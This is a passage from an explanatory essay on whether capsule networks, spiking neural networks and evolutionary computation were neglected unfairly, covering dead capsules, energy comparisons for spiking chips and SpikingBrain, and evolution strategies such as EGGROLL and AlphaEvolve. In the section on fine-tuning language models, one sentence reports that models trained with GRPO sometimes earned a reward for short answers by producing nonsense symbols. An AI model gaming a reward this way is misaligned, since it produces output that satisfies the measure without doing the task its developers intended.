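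Many capsules also died, meaning that their output stayed near zero for every image. In the fourth layer of the same network, 63% were dead. Dead capsules do not recover because the gradient for a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to its output, and the gradient for its output is proportional to those weights. Once both are close to zero, backpropagation barely changes either. A faster chip would not prevent this, because it would carry out the same calculation.

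Adding routing layers made capsule networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best network with two routing layers was right 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best with four and 43% for the best with six. Ordinary neural networks improved with depth once they had suitable hardware. Hooker describes how results on ImageNet jumped between 2011 and 2015 as networks became deeper.

Mitterreiter and colleagues write that networks do better with uniform routing, in which every share is fixed in advance, than with routing by agreement, but their detailed results support this only in part. On distorted digits, uniform routing won in all 21 of the listed designs, usually by three to six percentage points. On CIFAR-10, routing by agreement won in 19 of the 21 designs and tied in the other two, and some networks nearly collapsed without it. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification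 Models* (2023) also goes too far in reporting that every routing method so far has done worse than uniform or random routing. Routing by agreement helps on some tasks, even if it does not build a parse tree.

The study mostly covers the original form of routing, so a later version might avoid the problem. In *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) tested three well-known alternatives. They trained each with one to ten additional layers of capsules on five sets of images, and counted a capsule as dead if its average activity was 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Capsules died in all three, and more died as the networks got deeper. In one ten-layer network, trained to tell ten breeds of dog apart, every capsule was dead by the end of training and accuracy was 11.9%, barely better than guessing. Self-routing, in which each capsule computes its own shares without using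 agreement, was the most resilient of the three, but extra layers did not improve it either.

### How much the hardware still explains

Defenders of capsules can point out that ordinary deep networks once had the same trouble. Widrow could not train two layers in the 1960s because no usable gradient reached the first one, a problem researchers later solved by changing the units. Everett and colleagues make a similar comparison and suggest borrowing more of the remedies that worked for convolutional networks. One remedy, a shortcut that carries information past a layer, has already reduced the decline in deep capsule networks' performance, but they still do no better than shallow ones.

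Slow tools may have delayed the search for a better remedy by making every experiment take longer. This is the most plausible role left for the hardware explanation, but researchers were clearly able to try many variations, since Everett and colleagues had dozens of capsule designs to choose from. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) also describes custom graphics processor code that made capsule convolutions four times faster. In *CapsAcc*, Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique designed a chip for capsule networks, though only for running trained networks, not training new ones.

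Some of the computation and memory that capsule networks need also comes from their design and would be needed on any chip. In the original network, each pair of a lower and a higher capsule has its own table of weights. For digits, there are 1,152 lower capsules, 10 higher ones and 128 weights per pair, or about 1.5 million weights. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that the same design would need about 44 billion for ImageNet's larger pictures and 1,000 classes. They also compare routing with self-attention, the main operation in the transformer networks behind today's language models. For n vectors of d numbers each, routing takes on the order of n²d² steps and self-attention n²d + nd². With 100 vectors of 16 numbers, routing takes about 14 times as many steps. Capsules can still need less computation than a convolutional network, as Barham and Isard's model did, but self-attention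 combines vectors more efficiently.

A decisive experiment would train capsule networks and competing networks of several sizes on large photographs, with the same number of operations, equally optimized code and equal effort spent tuning the settings. If capsule networks improved faster with size, the hardware explanation would regain much of its plausibility, even if they still performed worse at the largest size. Spiking networks allow a more direct test because chips designed for them already exist.

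Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence points more to a flaw in the design than to a lack of tools. Capsule networks did worse than simple networks on small images, their parse tree did not form, and they performed worse as layers were added, for a reason unrelated to speed. Whether another design could successfully represent images as parts and wholes is still an open question. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude only that the 2017 network and its close relatives fail to do this.

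### Capsules in 2025

Capsule research has continued, and its best recent results are on the problem that first motivated it. In *EquiCaps*, Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of computer-generated pictures showing different views of about 52,000 objects, without telling it what the objects were. They then tested how well a small extra network could use what the first had learned to predict the rotation between two views. EquiCaps scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect. A standard convolutional network trained directly on the rotations scored 0.77, and the best non-capsule method that learned in a similar way to EquiCaps scored 0.75.

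EquiCaps did less well at recognizing the objects, getting 83.2% correct against 87.4% for the best rival. Its lead also shrank on a harder version of the test in which objects moved as well as turned. After training on both kinds of change, it was slightly ahead on rotation (0.71 to 0.69) and slightly behind on movement (0.62 to 0.64).

EquiCaps differs greatly from the 2017 network. Its capsules sit on top of an ordinary convolutional network and use self-routing, and an additional training goal keeps all of them in use. The researchers ran the final tests on the output of the convolutional network underneath, so the capsules served mainly to shape that network's training. This is a success for capsules as a component, but it gives little reason to hope that they will replace convolutional networks.

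Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MSPCaps*, stay closer to the original goal of classifying images. Their networks have between 344,000 and 10.9 million weights and need as few as 84 capsules in the first layer, compared with 1,152 in 2017. They report the best accuracy among capsule networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other collections of small images, one of clothing and one of house numbers. The first capsule paper, eight years earlier, used the same kinds of small images. Their baselines were other capsule networks, so the result shows progress within the field but not how far the field is behind other approaches.

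### Neglected only after a trial

Capsules are an odd example of a neglected approach. Hinton and others had described the concept in 2011 without attracting much interest, but the 2017 paper "made news", as Nair, Doshi and Keselj recall in *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021). It had a famous author who was confident in the idea and the backing of one of the richest laboratories in the world. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that the number of papers on capsules grew quickly at first and had roughly leveled off by 2022, although the most selective conferences were still accepting more of them each year. By 2023, Everett and colleagues were writing that interest had waned, mainly because the networks would not scale.

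Researchers therefore lost interest in capsules after trying them, which makes step 3 of the revival argument less useful here. If nobody has been able to test an approach, its dismissal is little evidence about its merits, and multilayer neural networks were in roughly that position in the 1960s. Researchers studied capsules for several years and built dozens of variants, and the doubts about them rest largely on experiments by people who had worked on improving them.

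## Spiking networks against a rival that keeps improving

Units in a spiking neural network communicate as nerve cells do, by sending brief, all-or-nothing pulses called spikes instead of numbers. Chips designed for such networks have existed for more than a decade, so supporters of spiking have less reason than supporters of capsules to blame the hardware lottery. The main promise of spiking is low energy use. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) reports savings of up to a thousandfold over conventional networks. But the saving depends on which conventional network the researchers chose for comparison, and conventional networks now need much less energy to run than they used to.

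### How a spiking neuron works

The usual model in AI is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a charge that builds up as input arrives and slowly leaks away. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and loses some of the charge:

vₜ = λvₜ₋₁ − θsₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here vₜ is the charge at time step t, λ is the fraction of the charge that remains from one step to the next, θ is the threshold and xₜ is the input. The spike sₜ is 1 if vₜ is at least θ, and 0 otherwise.

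Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the input is always 0.4. The charge rises from 0.4 to 0.76 and then to 1.08, so the neuron fires at the third step. The charge then drops to 0.38 and climbs again, and the neuron keeps firing every third step. With an input of 0.05, the charge would level off at 0.5 and the neuron would never fire.

The input xₜ is the sum of the weights on the connections that have just delivered a spike. Since a spike always counts as 1, the neuron only has to add weights and can ignore silent connections. An ordinary unit multiplies each weight by a number before adding, and the energy claim starts from this difference.

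### Two ways to train a spiking network

Spikes block ordinary backpropagation for the same reason that Widrow's sharp thresholds did in the 1960s: the slope is zero almost everywhere.

One way round this is to use a surrogate gradient. The network runs with real spikes, but during the backward pass the training program replaces the zero slope with a made-up one. The made-up slope is usually highest at the threshold and falls away on both sides, so a neuron that nearly fired gets a large correction and one far below the threshold gets little or none. The method works, but it takes a lot of computation and memory. A neuron's charge depends on its charge at earlier steps, so the program has to store every step and work back through all of them, and memory use grows with the number of steps.

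The other way is to train an ordinary network and convert it. *Reconsidering the energy efficiency of spiking neural networks* (Yan, Bai and Wong, 2024) does this by keeping each unit's output between 0 and 1 and rounding it down to a multiple of 1/T, where T is the number of time steps the spiking network will use. With five steps, an output of 0.67 becomes 0.6, which the spiking network can express as three spikes in five steps. The weights carry over unchanged. For VGG16, a widely used image recognition network, conversion changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

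A spiking network converted from an ordinary one starts as a copy of it, so it is unlikely to be much more accurate and must use less energy to be worth using. In *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, Ishikawa (2025) sees this dependence on ordinary networks as a sign of how hard it will be for spiking networks to replace them.

### The simple energy calculation

Researchers commonly assume that a multiply-and-add in an ordinary network takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an addition in a spiking network takes 0.9. Let r be the firing rate, the share of time steps at which an average neuron fires. Each connection then carries T × r spikes per image, and the spiking network uses less energy for arithmetic if

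T × r × 0.9 < 4.6, or T × r < 5.1.

With four steps and a firing rate of 20%, the spiking network uses 0.72 picojoules per connection, less than a sixth of its rival's 4.6. The condition is easy to meet. A network with five steps would meet it even if every neuron fired at every step, because 5 × 0.9 is 4.5, which is below 4.6.

The figure of 4.6 picojoules is for 32-bit numbers, which many networks don't need once trained. Quantization, or storing numbers with fewer bits, greatly reduces the energy used for arithmetic. For chips of the same generation, *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts a multiply-and-add at 1.5 picojoules with 16-bit numbers and 0.23 with 8-bit integers. A spiking network that averages half a spike per connection uses 0.45 picojoules per connection, about a tenth as much as the 32-bit network but about twice as much as the 8-bit one.

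That comparison is unfair because a spiking network can also use 8-bit weights. An 8-bit addition takes about 0.03 picojoules, so the spiking network would again use clearly less energy. Low-precision arithmetic alone therefore does not refute the claim that spiking networks use less energy. The simple calculation also leaves out how few bits the ordinary network needs to match a spiking one, how many of its operations a chip can skip, and the energy both networks use to move data.

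### A rival that carries the same information

A spiking neuron can send from zero to T spikes over T steps, so it can express T + 1 values if only the count matters. Three steps give four values, which fit in two bits, and 15 steps give 16 values, which fit in four. Yan and colleagues therefore compare each spiking network with an ordinary network of the same shape whose units output log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. Each extra bit doubles the number of values an ordinary unit can express, so the spiking network needs about twice as many steps to match it.

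Ordinary networks also contain many zeros, and a suitable chip can skip them. If a fraction γ of the outputs are zero, the spiking network saves arithmetic energy only if

T × r < k(1 − γ),

where k is the cost of a multiply-and-add divided by the cost of an addition. With the original k of 5.1 and 80% zeros, the limit falls from 5.1 to about 1. It falls further if the outputs have only two or three bits, because multiplying by such a small number takes little more work than adding.

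Yan and colleagues then add the energy needed to fetch weights, update charges and send signals across the chip. For a typical neuromorphic chip, with five time steps and 4-bit weights, they find that neurons must fire in fewer than about 5.7% of steps. This limits the average to 0.29 spikes per connection, about one-eighteenth of what the simple calculation allowed.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The original 2024 version of the paper gave a limit of 7% for VGG16 with six steps, and Ishikawa cites the same research for a limit of 6.4% with five to ten steps. If the assumed energy needed to move data is raised or lowered by half, the 5.7% figure ranges from 3.4% to 10.8%. Ishikawa's energy argument rests largely on this research, so it is not independent confirmation.

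To see where real networks fall, Yan and colleagues measured the firing rates of trained networks and put them into the energy model. These are the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that also gave capsule networks trouble:

| Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Firing rate | Energy use (low-precision network = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
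| 4 | 90.7% | 6.4% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

The low-precision networks were about as accurate as their spiking counterparts in every row. With three steps the spiking network saves 1% of the energy, but it is 11 points less accurate than with seven, and once it has enough steps to be competitive on accuracy, it no longer saves energy.

Transformers do worse because their neurons fire much more often, at roughly 30% of steps or more. At such rates, the chip uses less energy sending every bit, including zeros, than sending spikes individually. The energy ratio is then close to the number of steps divided by the number of bits. For a spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B with 15 steps and 4 bits, this estimate is 15/4 = 3.75, and the full energy model gives 3.79.

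### The cost of remembering the charge

A spiking neuron has to read and write memory to keep its charge from one time step to the next. In *STEP*, a set of standard tests for spiking transformers, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that memory access takes 3.12 picojoules per bit. At that rate, accessing a 32-bit charge takes about 100 picojoules, as much energy as 111 additions. That much energy is acceptable only because one neuron performs many additions each time its charge changes.

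In a comparison of three versions of a transformer with about 30 million weights, the full-precision network used 43.2 millijoules, nearly all of it for arithmetic. The spiking network used 17.2 millijoules, 60% less, but the quantized network used slightly less still, at 16.5. The spiking network used less energy than the quantized one for arithmetic (11.6 millijoules compared with 16.3) but much more for memory (5.6 compared with 0.2).

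The quantized network in this comparison does not multiply either. It handles each number one bit at a time, adding the weight if the bit is 1 and skipping it if the bit is 0, so it now has much of what made spiking networks attractive. Given how rough the assumptions are, the 4% difference between the totals is too small to show which network is better. It is also far smaller than the 60% saving that a comparison with the full-precision network would suggest.

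*Joint A-SNN* (2023) reached a result more favorable to spiking networks. It also counted data movement and still found that the spiking network used less energy. However, two of its assumptions favor spiking. It assumed that the ordinary network used 4.6 picojoules per multiply-and-add, the figure for 32-bit arithmetic, and that moving data took between about 0.16 and 1.6 picojoules per bit, at most half of Shen and colleagues' figure.

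### Neuromorphic chips and what they do now

The chips may improve too. In neuromorphic designs such as Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, each small core keeps its neurons' weights in its own memory and works only when a spike arrives. Spikes sent between cores have to carry routing information, so sending them takes a lot of energy. Yan and colleagues assume 3 picojoules per bit for a spike, based on the first Loihi, which is 12 times the 0.25 picojoules they assume for a bit in a regular stream of data.

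With that ratio, the spiking network used less energy in only one of 12 tests on small photographs. It used less in 11 tests with a ratio of 4 to 1, and in all 12 with a ratio of 1 to 1. A chip that used a third as much energy to move spikes could therefore reverse nearly all of the unfavorable results. This is the best argument for patience with spiking networks, particularly as the energy assumed for moving spikes comes from a first-generation chip.

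A sparser code could also help. In time-to-first-spike coding, a neuron fires at most once, and the timing of its spike encodes the value. Yan and colleagues estimate that this would make the spiking network more efficient in seven of the same 12 tests, using up to a third less energy. They calculated the energy from existing networks' outputs without training new ones, so the effect on accuracy is less clear. When Shen and colleagues used this code to feed images into spiking transformers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to between 82% and 84%.

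Most of the largest neuromorphic machines are for research. Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can simulate 1.15 billion neurons. The commercial products are much smaller. BrainChip and Innatera sell low-power chips for devices that must monitor sound or images continuously. SynSense has put a spiking processor on the same chip as an event camera, whose pixels register only changes in brightness.

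These jobs suit spiking well. A sensor in a quiet room detects almost nothing, so its neurons can easily stay below a firing rate of 5.7%. A photograph or a page of text has no quiet periods. But the right comparison for a spiking sensor chip is a small quantized network on a modern low-power chip, which could also sleep until a simple circuit detected sound or movement.

Chips for ordinary networks are improving as well. Ishikawa cites a 2.5-fold gain in energy efficiency over graphics processors for a Cerebras chip. Kudithipudi and colleagues expect neuromorphic computing to have its "AlexNet moment", but their systems will need to beat chips like these, just as AlexNet had to beat the best image recognition programs of 2012 rather than those of the 1980s.

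### SpikingBrain

The most ambitious attempt to use spikes in language models is SpikingBrain, a pair of models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation released in 2025. The larger model uses about 12 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers made both models by changing the design of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, and training it on about 150 billion more tokens, around 2% of what they estimate a model trained from scratch would need. They used hundreds of graphics processors from the Chinese company MetaX.

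Using ordinary numbers instead of spikes, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 74.2% for the original Qwen model and 65.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model, also without spikes, scored 73.6%, less than two points below Qwen. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of spiking separately and found that it lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger one.

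SpikingBrain2.0, a conversion of Qwen3-4B with 5 billion weights, followed in 2026. The conversion took only 14 billion tokens of extra training before fine-tuning (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *SpikingBrain2.0*). It averaged 66.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for the base version of Qwen3-4B and 65.2% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. These are respectable results for so little training, though both generations of SpikingBrain lost some of the ability of the models they started from.

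The papers report several large gains in efficiency, which have different causes:

| Reported gain | Evidence | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B starts answering 26.5 times sooner, given 1 million tokens | Measured on graphics processors | Cheaper attention |
| The same model starts more than 100 times sooner, given 4 million tokens | Qwen's time is an extrapolation | Cheaper attention |
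| SpikingBrain-7B uses 97.7% less arithmetic energy than with 16-bit numbers | Calculated for an idealized chip | 8-bit numbers and spikes |
| SpikingBrain2.0 starts answering 10 times sooner, given 4 million tokens | Measured on graphics processors | Cheaper attention |
| SpikingBrain2.0 runs up to 2.5 times faster again | Measured on graphics processors | 8-bit numbers, without spikes |
| SpikingBrain2.0's circuit uses 46.5% less power than an 8-bit circuit | Simulated | Spikes |

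The measured gains in speed come from changes to attention, not from spikes. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Both SpikingBrain designs replace most of this attention with methods that use only part of the text or compress it into a fixed-size summary. Other language models use similar methods.

Pan and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 by adding each component separately to a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. With 128,000 tokens of input, the original took 12.6 seconds to start answering, and the version with attention that needs less computation took 4.7 seconds. Adding spikes made no difference on graphics processors, because there the model stores each burst of spikes as a single whole number. Part of the 26.5-fold gain may also come from communication, since the two models used different methods to share work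 between processors. The tests of SpikingBrain2.0 used the same method for both models, which makes its tenfold gain easier to interpret.

The 97.7% energy saving comes from two changes. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic cuts the energy from 1.5 picojoules to 0.23, a factor of 6.5 that ordinary networks can get too. Replacing 8-bit multiplication with an average of 1.13 additions cuts it to 0.034, a further factor of 6.8. Only the second factor is due to spiking, and it leaves out the energy for controlling the chip and much of the energy for memory. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real chips fetch weights in blocks, so a silent neuron may not save any memory access.

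The simulation of SpikingBrain2.0's circuit is more realistic. Pan and colleagues designed the spiking circuit and an 8-bit equivalent in detail and simulated both with data from the real network, but manufactured neither. The spiking circuit was 71% smaller and needed 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for the 8-bit one. Milliwatts measure energy per second, so the energy saving also depends on how long each circuit takes. The spiking circuit takes in each number one bit at a time, over seven steps, and if it took twice as long as the 8-bit circuit, the saving would be gone.

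It is also debatable how much of SpikingBrain is spiking. Its neurons have no leak, and they turn each value into a whole number in one step. That number is then coded in binary, one digit per step, so a count of 256 takes about eight steps instead of 256. This avoids the main penalty that Yan and colleagues found for language models. It also makes the calculation very similar to that of the quantized network in Shen and colleagues' comparison, which processes numbers bit by bit and skips the zeros. If the two approaches keep converging, the difference between them may become mostly one of name.

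SpikingBrain weakens one of Ishikawa's objections, that spikes carry too little information for a network to relate distant words in a text. Spikes lowered its scores by only a point or two. However, the models use spikes for the inputs to large weight multiplications and do the attention calculation in ordinary numbers.

It is also unclear which component makes spiking image transformers accurate. When Shen and colleagues fixed part of the attention mechanism at random values in three of these models, none lost more than 0.35 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Cutting the convolutional layers at the front from four to one lowered the accuracy of one model, Spikformer, from 95% to 78%. Most of its ability seems to come from convolution, a technique borrowed from ordinary networks.

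### An undecided case

Companies sell chips based on spiking networks, and the energy comparison depends on an overhead that engineers may be able to reduce, so "never paid off" would be too harsh a verdict. "Paid off in a niche" may turn out to be right for always-on sensors, but the fact that companies sell these chips does not show that they use less energy than the best alternative.

The case for spiking networks is best described as undecided. For large language models, the evidence leans against them, since the measured gains come from other techniques and the gains from spikes have been shown only in calculations and simulations. Pan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that neuromorphic hardware was "not yet widely available", which helps explain why the decisive measurement has not been made.

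That measurement would compare a spiking network on a manufactured chip with a quantized network of equal accuracy on the best ordinary chip available at the time. It would count all the energy used for the task, including memory and communication. If the spiking network used two to three times less energy on sensor data, "paid off in a niche" would be justified. A similar saving on a large language model would make spiking networks a serious competitor to today's leading approach. If chips that move spikes using little energy became available and spiking networks still used more energy than their rivals, even on sensor data, "never paid off" would be the fairer description.

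## Evolutionary computation and its return inside deep learning

Evolutionary computation has a clearer record than spiking networks, because its methods now fine-tune language models and improve code that Google runs in its data centers. It counts as a failure only if success means displacing neural networks. This neglected method has instead returned by being absorbed into the dominant approach.

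Evolutionary computation has three main branches. Genetic algorithms usually write each candidate solution as a string of symbols, then make new candidates by joining parts of two good ones and changing a few symbols at random. Genetic programming does the same with computer programs. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel had developed by the 1970s, work on lists of numbers and vary them by adding random noise.

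Engineers found uses for evolutionary methods well before the deep learning boom, so even in 2006 it was too harsh to say that the methods had never been useful. That year NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas whose odd bent-wire shape came from an evolutionary program.

### How an evolution strategy finds a direction

An evolution strategy can train a neural network without backpropagation. It makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores every copy on the task. It then averages the noise, weighted by the scores, and moves the weights in that direction:

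θ ← θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σₙ Rₙεₙ

Here θ is the list of weights, α is the step size, εₙ is the noise for copy n, and σ scales that noise. Copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ and gets the score Rₙ.

The two-weight network used earlier to explain backpropagation shows that this works. Its input is 2, its weights are 0.5 and 3, and the right answer is 5. Let the score be minus the squared error, let σ be 0.1, and use four copies with tidy noise instead of random noise:

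| Noise | Weights | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.6 and 3.1 | 3.72 | −1.64 |
| (1, −1) | 0.6 and 2.9 | 3.48 | −2.31 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.4 and 3.1 | 2.48 | −6.35 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.4 and 2.9 | 2.32 | −7.18 |

For the first weight, the formula gives (−1.64 − 2.31 + 6.35 + 7.18) / (4 × 0.1), or about 24. For the second, it gives (−1.64 + 2.31 − 6.35 + 7.18) / (4 × 0.1), or about 3.8. These are close to the rates from backpropagation, which showed the error falling at rates of 24 and 4 as the weights rise. With a step size of 0.01, both methods move the weights to 0.74 and 3.04.

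The evolution strategy never computed a slope inside the network, so it would work just as well with sharp thresholds like Widrow's, or with a score based only on whether the final answer was right.

The drawback is that each copy yields only one number, however many weights the network has, whereas one backward pass yields a slope for every weight. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates the resulting error for a table of weights with m rows and n columns. If the score changes roughly linearly over the range of the noise, an estimate from N random directions has an expected squared error of (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an ordinary size in a language model, 30 directions give an expected squared error about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient, so the estimate is almost entirely noise. Large networks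 therefore seemed to need impossibly many copies.

### From games to language models

In 2017 a group at OpenAI that included Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, used evolution strategies to train networks for Atari games and simulated control tasks. The method performed comparably to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. It was also easy to split across many machines, because the machines only had to exchange scores. But evolution strategies needed more trial data than reinforcement learning, and the networks had a few million weights at most. As language models grew to billions of weights, most researchers lost interest in the method.

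In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied an evolution strategy to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The models had already learned language through backpropagation, and the evolution strategy was used only to fine-tune them, meaning to train them further for a particular task. The team included Miikkulainen and Hodjat, who in 2018 had forecast a breakthrough for evolutionary computation. The team blames the method's earlier neglect on a "pessimistic perception" of how well it would scale.

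The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used more than a thousand. To save memory, their program stored each copy's random seed and recreated the noise layer by layer when needed.

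The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that many developers use for language models. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5%. In another test, which rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes earned the reward by producing nonsense symbols, which the evolution strategy never did.

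A few months later, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolutionary code and a different implementation of GRPO. Two models appear in both studies of Countdown:

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu | Best GRPO, Qiu | Evolution strategy, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
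| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO did far better in the second. Much of the evolution strategy's original lead probably came from a weak GRPO baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, six of them by about four points or less.

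In other experiments, the evolution strategy was roughly as accurate as GRPO on the task it was trained for. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on four tasks. After 300 rounds, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points. Most of the field had thought the method unworkable for a model of this size.

The two methods differ more in their side effects. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues also found that their model lost earlier skills, and that it kept losing them after it had stopped improving at Countdown.

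The explanation that Hoy and colleagues give for this also helps to explain why 30 copies are enough. In most directions, a small change to the weights makes no difference to the task. Noise in those directions builds up like a random walk, a series of steps that each go a random way. If the scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and α includes the division by σ, the length of the walk after T rounds is about

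α × √(dT/N),

where d is the number of weights. With an α of 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 copies, this comes to 87. The measured change after the first task was 87.3, while GRPO had changed the weights by only 1.0. Nearly all of the evolution strategy's movement was drift. The drift hardly affects the task in training, so the small useful part can still add up, but it can damage other abilities.

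### EGGROLL

Larger populations would reduce the drift, but they run inefficiently on graphics processors. These chips are fast when they can load a table of weights once and use it for many inputs, but a copy with its own noise needs a separate table.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, get round this with a method called EGGROLL. It builds each table of noise from two lists of random numbers, a and b, so that the entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. Mathematicians call this a rank-one table. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, ordinary noise needs 4,096² = 16,777,216 random numbers, while rank-one noise needs 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192, about 2,000 times fewer.

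The saving in computation follows from the same structure. If x is the input to a layer with weights W, then

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x).

Every copy uses the same W, so the chip can do the large multiplication by W for all of them in one batch. Each copy then adds its own correction, which requires computing one dot product and scaling one list of numbers. With billion-weight models and large populations, this made training more than a hundred times faster and reached up to 91% of the speed of just running the model. The final update can have a rank higher than one because it averages the noise of many copies.

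Kaya and Hashemi examined how much error this shortcut adds. Rank-one noise adds 2(m + n + 1) to the factor mn + 1 in the error formula. At a width of 4,096, this adds 16,386 to 16.8 million, an increase of 0.098%. The shortcut can also introduce a systematic error, which a larger population does not remove. They constructed a function on which rank-one noise pushes the weights away from the best point, while rank-two noise pulls them towards it. The systematic error disappears if the score is a quadratic function of the weights, and it shrinks as the noise gets smaller.

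They also developed a variant of EGGROLL called LOO-ROLL. EGGROLL scores each table of noise twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. LOO-ROLL scores it once and compares that score with the other copies' average, which leaves time for more copies or more rounds. Given equal time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning tests and significantly worse in none. A model with 8 billion weights gained 14.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

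### The reported win over backpropagation

All of these language models first learned from text by backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train one from scratch, and it beat a network trained by backpropagation. This would be the best evidence that evolution could replace gradients, so the details of the comparison matter:

| | EGGROLL | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Recurrent, 6 layers, width 256 | Transformer, 6 layers, width 256 |
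| Number format | 8-bit integers | 32-bit floating point |
| Training method | Population of 1,048,576 | Plain gradient descent on small batches |
| Prediction error (bits per byte, lower is better) | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| Relative computing time | About 180 | 1 |

Both networks learned to predict text one character at a time, with 16 sequences in each training step. They differed in design, number format and training method, so the result does not show which of these explains it. The backpropagation baseline was also weak because it did not use Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Developers normally train transformers with Adam, and Sarkar and colleagues used it in another experiment.

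The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can train a language model that ordinary backpropagation cannot handle directly, because integer weights cannot change by tiny amounts. It also suggests that the method could be useful when data is scarce but computing power is plentiful, since larger populations got more out of the same 16 sequences at each step. It is not evidence that evolution could train a large language model at a competitive cost.

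EGGROLL's fine-tuning results come from a fairer comparison. On Countdown, with the same hardware and time, it brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% accuracy, while GRPO reached 23%. That model was an RWKV, a recurrent design that uses little memory and so leaves room for many copies. With ordinary transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Evolution strategies for spiking networks

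Spiking networks seem a natural use for evolution strategies, which don't need gradients. In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) used EGGROLL to train a two-layer spiking network to recognize handwritten digits recorded by an event camera. The network identified 79.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 94.0% when trained with surrogate gradients.

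The evolutionary runs lasted only 100 rounds, so longer training might narrow the gap. Some runs also failed badly, including one that ended at 58%. A neuromorphic chip might be able to train itself with this method, because it would only have to run the network, without a backward pass. Patankar and Gowda used an ordinary graphics card and did not measure energy, so this is still untested.

### AlphaEvolve

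The most productive return of evolutionary computation has been closer to genetic programming. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced at Google DeepMind, improves programs as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that scores any program.
2. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database as a parent, and some others as inspiration.
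3. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, and the result goes into the database.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The database keeps a variety of good programs so that the search does not converge on one idea too soon. A language model can propose changes that make sense, whereas classical genetic programming makes random changes, most of which break the program.

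AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Some other methods also use fewer than 49, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the list of multiplications by gradient descent, rather than evolving the list itself. Improving the program took 15 rounds of changes. The discovery therefore relied on backpropagation to train the language model, evolution to improve the search program, and gradient descent again to find the final answer.

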